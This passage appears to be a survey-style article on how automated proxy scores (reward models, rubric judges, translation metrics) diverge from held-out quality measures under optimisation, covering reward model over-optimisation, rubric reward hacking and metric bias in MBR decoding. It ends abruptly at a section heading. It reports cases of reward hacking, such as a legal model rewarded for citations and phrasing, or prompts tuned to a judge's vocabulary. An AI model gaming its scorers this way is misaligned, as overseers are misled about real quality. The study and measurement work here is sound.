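# Automated scores and held-out criteria in the optimisation of language model outputs

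## The optimised score and the held-out criterion

Developers of language models often try to improve a model's outputs by raising an automated score. The score may come from a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a second language model working through a checklist, a translation metric, or a suite of software tests. It stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as whether a medical answer is correct and leaves nothing important out. A higher score does not establish whether that quality has improved. To find out, researchers measure the same outputs again with an instrument that the optimisation did not use.

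The optimised score and the held-out criterion can differ on the same short answer. A user asks how to reduce electricity use at home, and a model replies, "Use LED bulbs and unplug idle devices when possible." *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes this question and reply in the instructions for its judges, which are language models that grade outputs. Suppose a checklist item requires the answer to mention lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. A lenient judge would mark the item as met because the reply mentions two of the three, while a strict judge would mark it as not met because the thermostat is missing. The instructions require the strict reading, in which an item with several parts is met only if the output meets every part. The exception is an item that introduces its list with "such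 as" or "for example", for which LED bulbs alone would be enough. All the judges in the study received these instructions but still disagreed about which items an answer had met.

The *proxy score* is the automated score that training, search or selection tries to raise. A *held-out criterion* is a measure of the same outputs that plays no part in producing or choosing them. The same measure can serve as either. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that reward models and evaluation metrics both take in generated text and return a number for its quality. Researchers introduced BLEURT, for example, as a metric for generated text and later tried it as a reward. If a team checks the held-out score of every saved version of a model and releases the best one, the criterion is no longer held out, even though it hasn't changed, because the team has used it to choose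 the outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) recommends a final, untouched evaluation set for this reason.

### Gap, transfer and coverage

The *proxy gap* is the proxy score minus the held-out score, on the same outputs and the same scale. The *transfer ratio* is the gain on the held-out criterion divided by the gain on the proxy score over the same optimisation. With P for the proxy score, H for the held-out score, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

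proxy gap = P − H

transfer ratio = (H₁ − H₀) / (P₁ − P₀)

A transfer ratio of 1 means the whole proxy gain carried over to the held-out measure, and a ratio of 0 means none of it did. A negative ratio means the outputs got worse by the held-out measure while the proxy score went up. Researchers call the stage at which this happens *over-optimisation*. The gap grows by the proxy gain multiplied by one minus the transfer ratio.

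Held-out criteria often concern *coverage*, the share of required items (facts, obligations, features) that an output contains or handles. *Strict coverage* counts an item only if the output fully meets it.

In an invented example, a rubric (a weighted list of criteria for one prompt) has ten items of equal weight. A lenient judge supplies the proxy score, and a strict panel of stronger judges, not used in the optimisation, supplies the held-out score. After optimisation, the proxy score has risen from 5 items credited to 9, and the held-out score from 4 to 5.

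| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge (proxy score) | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Strict panel (held-out score) | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Proxy gap | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

The transfer ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so a quarter of the apparent improvement carried over. Suppose also that the lenient judge credits everything the panel credits. It then credited 1 of the 6 items that the panel rejected before optimisation, and 4 of the 5 that the panel rejected afterwards. If the judge had kept crediting one rejected item in six, it would have given the later output about 0.58. The rest of the rise to 0.9 must come from a change in the output towards items that this particular judge misgrades.

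That reasoning relies on the growth of the gap, which is better evidence than its size. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare a training judge with a stronger judge whose "gold" score is their best estimate of quality. They do not interpret the size of the gap, because the stronger judge is not ground truth. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve by a constant, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes, and that this cannot be ruled out from the two curves alone.

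Wahi notes that the gap depends on the proxy's units and zero point, and advises reporting both scores alongside it. Shifting the zero point does not affect the transfer ratio, which uses only differences, but changing the units of one score does. The ratio also becomes erratic when the proxy gain is small. A ratio near zero is easier to trust, because no choice of units can produce or remove it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports such a case in a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the study's measure of true reward oscillated around zero.

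"Strict" has a second meaning in this literature. The item rule gives an output credit for each item it meets in full, whereas a whole-output rule fails the output if any required item is missing. *Win by Silence* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) applies a rule of the second type to venture plans that a language model revises for a higher score. A checking program named GATE withholds the entire score if a plan claims any material change without meeting the obligations attached to it. In the ten-item example, strict coverage rises from 0.4 to 0.5 under the item rule but is zero both times under the whole-output rule. Even a strong output will often fail the whole-output rule, since one with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten items meets all ten only 35% of the time. The rule suits tasks in which a single omission ruins the result, such as a plan missing a step that later steps depend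 on, but it doesn't credit partial progress. Unless qualified, "strict coverage" means the item rule.

### How optimisation raises a score

The simplest method, *best-of-n*, leaves the model unchanged. It produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It can only return something the model would have written anyway, but a larger n brings in rarer outputs, including some whose proxy scores are too high. Wahi works through a toy model with five possible outputs. The output with the largest scoring error is a poor answer (true quality 0.10) that the model produces once in 200 attempts and that has a perfect proxy score of 1.00. Best-of-16 returns this answer about 8% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it more than 99% of the time. Average true quality therefore rises at first, from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows.

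Researchers measure how far an optimised model has moved from the original by its *KL divergence*. For each output that the new model produces, they divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and then they average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely wrote. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues (2025). The bound is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

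A larger KL divergence does not always mean a larger gap between the proxy score and the true value, however. Wahi gives a case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy wrongly scores the second as 1. The gap starts at one third. A large move towards the first output (KL divergence 0.280) shrinks it to 0.15, while a very small move towards the second (0.013) raises it to 0.4. A small KL divergence does limit how much the gap can change. If the proxy's errors on single outputs all lie within a range of width M, the gap can change by at most M√(KL/2). With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, this limit is 0.1, which is useful. At the 1.84 that the bound allows for best-of-16, it is 0.96, which hardly constrains a gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

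*Reinforcement learning* changes the model's parameters. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, often with a penalty on KL divergence to keep the model near its starting point. Many of the checklist studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to one prompt. Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both sample 16 answers per prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers scoring 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would get values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the update would make the last two more likely and the first two less likely. Uniform leniency does no harm here, because if a judge gives every answer ten points too many, subtracting the mean removes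 them. If the judge is lenient towards only some answers, the subtraction doesn't remove the difference, and training amplifies it.

*Prompt search* rewrites the model's standing instructions and leaves its parameters unchanged. A search program proposes new versions of the instructions, scores the outputs that each version produces on a set of tasks, and keeps the best version. Anyone can read the winning text, but its effect on outputs may be hard to predict. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision in doing so did not change.

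An agent can also edit its own draft in response to the score and resubmit it. In Manchuliantsau's experiments, a model restructured each plan five times, and in one condition the score was its only feedback. A shortcut that a model finds this way spoils the output it is revising, and if the shortcut enters a shared prompt or the model's parameters, it affects every later output as well.

All of these methods favour high-scoring outputs, whether or not the scores are accurate. This does harm only if the scoring errors favour some outputs over others and the method can reach the favoured ones. Wahi observes that a proxy that exceeds true quality by the same constant everywhere still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n under such a proxy causes no systematic decline however large n becomes. Goodhart's law, which Gehrmann cites from Goodhart (1984), is therefore too strong if read literally,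 since it holds that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when an optimisation raises the proxy score by means that do not serve the goal the proxy stands for, whether or not the model does so deliberately.

### Four kinds of held-out criterion

The held-out check closest to the optimised score uses the same criteria but different judges. Mahmoud and colleagues built a reference panel, a set of stronger judges used only for evaluation, from three models by different developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The training judge and the panel grade the same answers to the same prompts by the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between their scores must come from the judging. The comparison cannot reveal anything the rubrics leave out, and strong judges may miss some of the same things as weak ones.

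Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this difficulty by introducing the error themselves. They take an ordinary judge's score as the clean reward and add a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The gap between the two scores is then the average bonus, and its source is known. The clean reward is clean only in that it contains no added bonus, and any biases in the ordinary judge's scoring remain.

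A different set of criteria can show what the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel models compare answers without the rubric, on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. They also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When two sets of criteria give different results, the difference may reflect a real loss of quality or only a different weighting of the same qualities.

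Coverage needs its own criterion, because a text can be accurate and still omit most of what it should contain, and general grading detects omissions poorly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, a model-based checker gave complete notes a mean score of 0.9612 and notes with omissions 0.9323. A prompt search produced longer, sensible instructions for the checker, but on held-out notes the difference narrowed slightly, from 0.0289 to 0.0272. Asking judges directly for a coverage score does not solve the problem either. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that all the judges it tested scored the coverage of reasoning chains too generously, even with 70% of the middle steps deleted. Zangari and Picca (2026), in *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation*, measure separately how much of a text a reference supports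 (fidelity) and how much of the reference the text recovers (coverage), and find that coverage is typically lower.

A third option is to keep the scorer and change the test items. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search chose a prompt using 24 tasks, and the researchers then applied the same composite reward to 500 tasks on other topics. The score on the new tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. New items can expose a prompt that contains answers to particular cases or that scored highest partly by luck. Wahi points out that if the judge rewards a certain phrase everywhere, a prompt that exploits the phrase will do well on new items too.

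People can serve as the held-out criterion, and in many tasks the proxy was meant to predict their judgement. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) scores 1,600 summaries with a reward model and a judge and keeps human ratings as the target, with 480 summaries for calibration and 1,120 for evaluation. Human labels can also check a model-based panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each of two domains, medicine and science. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' "fail" labels with a macro-F1 of just over 80 out of 100 in both domains (macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the "pass" and "fail" classes). The individual panel members scored about as high, within the range of agreement between human raters on HealthBench. Experts are therefore a noisy standard,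 and they are also scarce. Gehrmann raises a more serious limit, citing evidence that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect.

A gap between the two scores can have at least four causes. The judge may give an output credit for something it does not contain (judge error), or the criteria may leave out something that matters (missing criteria). The winning candidate may owe part of its score to chance (selection noise), and an improvement on one set of tasks may not extend to another (failure to generalise). Several of these can occur in the same study, and a single held-out criterion will usually detect only some of them.

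## Reward models checked against a larger reward model

Tracking human judgement throughout an optimisation requires fresh ratings at every stage, and enough of them to detect small differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a reward model. Their experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and later studies of over-optimisation build on their design.

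*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* reward model, as the truth. A language model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the researchers labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They produced 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score of the results.

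A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score, r. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, under the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses such models as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify a response.

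The appendix gives the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but when averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly, levels off and then falls, while the proxy score continues to rise.

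### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to zero and used d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the distance from that model. Two formulas fitted the gold score R (logarithms here are natural):

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers found the formulas by trial, not from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

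Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. Past the peak, any further optimisation has a negative transfer ratio. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance under best-of-n, and at e (about 2.72) times the peak distance under reinforcement learning.

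Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The usual formula for its divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives these values:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 3.24 | 1.14 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so stopping at n = 100 gives 94% of the maximum gold score with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak. For reinforcement learning, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.48, a divergence of about 20. At twice that distance, it drops to 0.55.

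Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which Gao and colleagues treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n almost always returns the better one once n is large, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain duplicates, which is more plausible for long answers than for short ones. The correction changes the horizontal axis, and therefore the fitted coefficients, but not the gold score measured at each n.

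### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. With the data and the optimised model held constant, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for all proxy sizes, and β decreased as size increased.

More preference data also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

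The size of the optimised model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. They compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same proxy gap. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different pattern when they trained story-writing models of four sizes against a judge that reasons before it gives a verdict. The gold rating peaked around training step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter writer, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter writer, and near the end of the run, at about step 460, for the two smallest. A larger model may diverge further from its starting point in each step, so the two results need not conflict. However, they suggest that a training schedule chosen for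 a small model may be too long for a large one.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the usual penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty kept the model from diverging further, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm also limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of the divergence even without a penalty.

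The divergence is also not a fair basis for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, and that the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected transfer ratio is the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. This ratio is never negative, and it stays the same however hard one optimises. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the ratio is 0.8. Gao and colleagues attribute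 the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training pairs, so the proxy continues to reward length beyond the point where it helps.

If that account is right, new labels for the model's current outputs should help. Splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, adds βd log k to the gold score if the coefficients stay constant and distances add up across rounds. In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would add 1.24 at the distance where the single-round score peaked. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

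Yang and colleagues also found this rise and fall under rubric rewards, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in three methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Ensembles as an early remedy

If each proxy has its own errors, an output that exploits one proxy's errors should score poorly with the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with five proxies trained on the same data from different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

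Suppose that five proxies give one answer scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and all give another answer 0.6. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.7 to 0.6, because one proxy gave it 2.0. The second answer wins if they are ranked by their lowest score, 0.6 to 0.3, or by the variance rule with a multiplier of 0.5, 0.6 to 0.49.

Coste and colleagues used openly available models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they made the preference labels noisy by reversing a quarter of them. Under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gain looks smaller when answers are compared prompt by prompt. With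 noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble's answer beat the single proxy's on about 58% of prompts. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered the gold score considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic about ensembles. They trained reward models on human preferences and varied the random seed either in pretraining, when a model first learns language from a large body of text, or only in the later training on preferences. The resulting models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time. Reward models gave noticeably higher scores to each other's chosen outputs if they shared the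 same pretraining. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better than the kind Coste and colleagues had used, but they take more computation to build and could not detect errors that all their members shared. For example, models tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and summaries tuned for factual accuracy became too short.

Later designs aimed to use less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that share most of their parameters, averages of several models' parameters, and mixtures of specialised sub-models, though the mixtures generally take more computation to run.

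### How far the preference data allows one to optimise

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

Their argument uses a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ, and a proportion p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. Two limits apply. A model that has moved by a divergence of K can raise its expected score by at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best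 of m independent normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons achieves a gain of this order, and that noisy labels do not change the form of the law. They advise letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

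If p is 1%, the data limit with 600 comparisons is 2.3σ, and best-of-34 uses all of the useful divergence. With 300,000 comparisons the limit is 4.2σ, which corresponds to an n of about 16,000. So 500 times as much data allows nearly 500 times as many samples but less than doubles the attainable gain. When the number of comparisons M is large, doubling the gain requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

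To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score on each curve. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

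This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root fit better for the larger proxies, significantly so when the labels were clean. Aouad and colleagues added data by including more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets were also more varied.

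The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, yet every evaluation prompt was new, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising. In the theory, p has to represent all of that generalisation. The bound also levels off where real gold scores may fall, so it gives the most that careful optimisation could achieve but cannot predict the damage from optimising too far. The experiments included no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning.

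### When the gold score is wrong

For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". This design treats the gold model's mistakes as truth, and a proxy trained on its labels may well reproduce them.

Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy hide over-optimisation, since both models give high scores to the same bad outputs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results on shared pretraining support the concern. If so, human-judged quality may peak before the gold score does. Eisenstein and colleagues had trained their large evaluator on the same data as the smaller reward models, so they added a judge from another model family that was not trained on that data. Errors that only the gold model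 makes have the opposite effect, because its score can fall while quality holds steady.

Raychev and colleagues provide the most direct test. Their gold evaluator is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which received more votes. It agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. That figure is for stories written by people, but the experiment uses the evaluator on stories written by the models being optimised. The researchers trained smaller judges on the evaluator's labels, then used those judges to train the story-writing models.

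One run showed the familiar divergence between steps 320 and 460, when the writer's rating from its training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The training judge would therefore choose the later version's story about 72% of the time. The gold evaluator would choose the earlier version's about 85% of the time, and no human readers were asked which they preferred.

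The gold evaluator also rated writers trained by verdict-only judges above writers trained by judges that reasoned first in seven of eight settings, although the reasoning judges agreed with it more often on a fixed set of pairs. The gold evaluator gives only a verdict, and Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that it favours writers trained by judges like itself. They had a different, much larger model compare the best writers from two of the settings. The gold ratings imply that the writers trained by verdict-only judges should win about three-quarters of these comparisons, but they won 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. This result makes the gold ranking poor evidence about which stories people would prefer, but it does not establish which evaluator is right, because the sample is small and the second model belongs to the same family and used different instructions.

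In one of those two settings, 94% of the stories from the writer with the verdict-only judge began with the same line. The gold evaluator only compares two stories written for the same prompt, so its rating cannot reflect repetition across prompts, though a person who read ten of the stories would notice it immediately.

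## Machine translation: one metric chooses, people and other metrics check

Machine translation researchers have a large stock of human ratings, which the reward model experiments lacked. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which people rate the submitted translations. Developers train automatic metrics on these ratings, and some then use the metrics to choose what a translation system outputs. The metric becomes a proxy score, and the held-out criterion can be new human ratings of the chosen translations or other metrics that were not used to choose them.

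String metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the word or character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET, a neural metric, is a multilingual language model with an extra output layer, trained to predict the human rating from the source sentence, the translation and a reference (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). Neural metrics agree with human raters much better than string metrics, which makes them attractive targets for optimisation.

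### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The traditional way to produce a translation is beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and looks for the most probable complete one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks instead for the translation that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might have written. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this procedure:

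1. Draw 100 translations of the sentence from the model at random, following the model's own probabilities.
2. Take one of them as the candidate and score it with a metric against each sample in turn, as if that sample were the human reference.
3. Average these scores.
4. Do the same for every other candidate, and output the one with the highest average.

With x for the source sentence, C for the candidates, S for the samples they are compared with (here the same 100) and u for the metric:

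output = the h in C that maximises (1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, s), summed over every s in S

In decision theory, the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss. If the samples reflected how likely each translation is to be right, and the metric u measured real quality, MBR would return the candidate with the highest expected quality. In practice u has errors, so MBR returns the candidate with the highest average score, errors included. MBR resembles best-of-n, but it scores candidates by comparing them with each other, so 100 samples need up to 10,000 comparisons.

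An invented example with three candidates shows the effect. The German source says that Green left a band in 1970, three years after it was founded.

- A: "Green left the band in 1970, just three years after its foundation."
- B: "Green left the band in 1980, only three years after it was formed."
- C: "Green quit the group in 1970, only three years after it was formed."

B has the wrong year, but it shares its opening with A and its ending with C. Suppose a metric scores the wording of each pair, giving 0.80 for A and B, 0.84 for B and C, and 0.70 for A and C, and then subtracts a penalty if the years differ.

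| Candidate | Average with a penalty of 0.02 | Average with a penalty of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| B (wrong year) | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.67 |

With the small penalty, MBR returns B, although two of the three samples have the right year. With the larger penalty, it returns C. Only the metric's penalty for a wrong number has changed; the translation model is the same.

### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

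Amrhein and Sennrich found errors in numbers and names when they used COMET to choose translations. One output gave the wrong year, 1980, for Green's departure from the band. Another misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene". In such cases, most of the 100 sampled translations had the correct number or name.

To count these errors, they translated about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. A program extracted the numbers from each source and translation and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of the source's numbers that appear in the translation with the share of the translation's numbers that appear in the source. For people's names, the program compared the translation with a human reference. They tested two versions of COMET, trained on different kinds of human rating.

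| Method | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

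The program also flags correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", and the human reference scored only about 93 on numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the flagged numbers by hand. They found real errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, and 7.2% and 16.6% with the two COMET versions.

To measure how much COMET deducts for each kind of error, the researchers changed one detail of a reference translation, kept the 100 comparison samples fixed, and recorded the change in the average score. Altering a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, a name by 0.068, and an ordinary noun by 0.232. Replacing the reference with a second, equally valid human translation moved the score up or down by an average of 0.111, so harmless differences in phrasing can outweigh a wrong number. The deductions grew when good human translations replaced the samples, but numbers still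 counted for far less than nouns, so the noisy samples do not fully explain COMET's low sensitivity to numbers.

Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to repair the metric. They inserted errors into existing translations, lowered the translations' human ratings by a fixed penalty, and added about 61,000 of these synthetic examples to 640,000 real ones. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to noun errors, but single-digit substitutions remained a weak point. The F1 scores were higher than the 2020 version's in all four columns of the table, but always lower than those of the better of the two string metrics.

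Retraining changed COMET's correlation with human rankings of translation systems by no more than 0.006 on average. The usual way of validating a metric therefore barely detects a flaw that MBR reveals. Beam search makes few such errors, so a metric that is insensitive to them can still rank beam-search systems well. The study covers one metric and one language pair, and its translation models were already behind the state of the art in 2022.

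### Gains on the chosen metric and on others

Human raters have often preferred MBR translations to those from traditional decoding, so the gains are at least partly real. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that neural metrics overestimate the quality of MBR translations chosen with the same metric or a correlated one, an effect they call *metric bias*. Choosing translations with a combination of metrics agreed better with human judgement than choosing with one. Their experiments used a single translation model with 128 samples per source, and one person rated each translation.

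Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give a more detailed breakdown. They drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation, and chose among them by MBR. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word or word fragment at each step. For English to Chinese, the scores changed as follows:

| Evaluation metric | Greedy | Change with COMET choosing | Change with BLEURT choosing |
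|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | +1.16 | −0.16 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | −0.34 | +1.44 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | +0.72 | +0.42 |
| XCOMET | 87.27 | +0.68 | +0.34 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| chrF | 43.23 | −3.48 | −4.32 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | −4.25 | −5.32 |

Choosing translations with a metric raised that metric's own score most clearly. Scores on the other neural metrics mostly improved too, while scores on both string metrics fell. COMET and BLEURT disagreed for this language direction, but every pair of neural metrics agreed for the other three, so a team that checked a COMET gain with BLEURT on those languages would have found it confirmed.

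The averages do not show how scores shifted for individual sentences. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, which improved translations without using a metric, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from COMET-based MBR, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, and COMET rose while chrF fell in roughly a third. Even sentences with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

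Language models used as judges behaved in the same way. When the judge Prometheus 2 chose Chinese-to-English translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

The conflict was milder when a metric was used to select training data rather than the final output. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million. Selecting the pairs with CometKiwi improved scores on every metric compared with random selection, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. These results are good evidence of a real gain, but they don't establish which metric selects best, because each of the three metrics tried for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection.

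### Why a second metric is only partly independent

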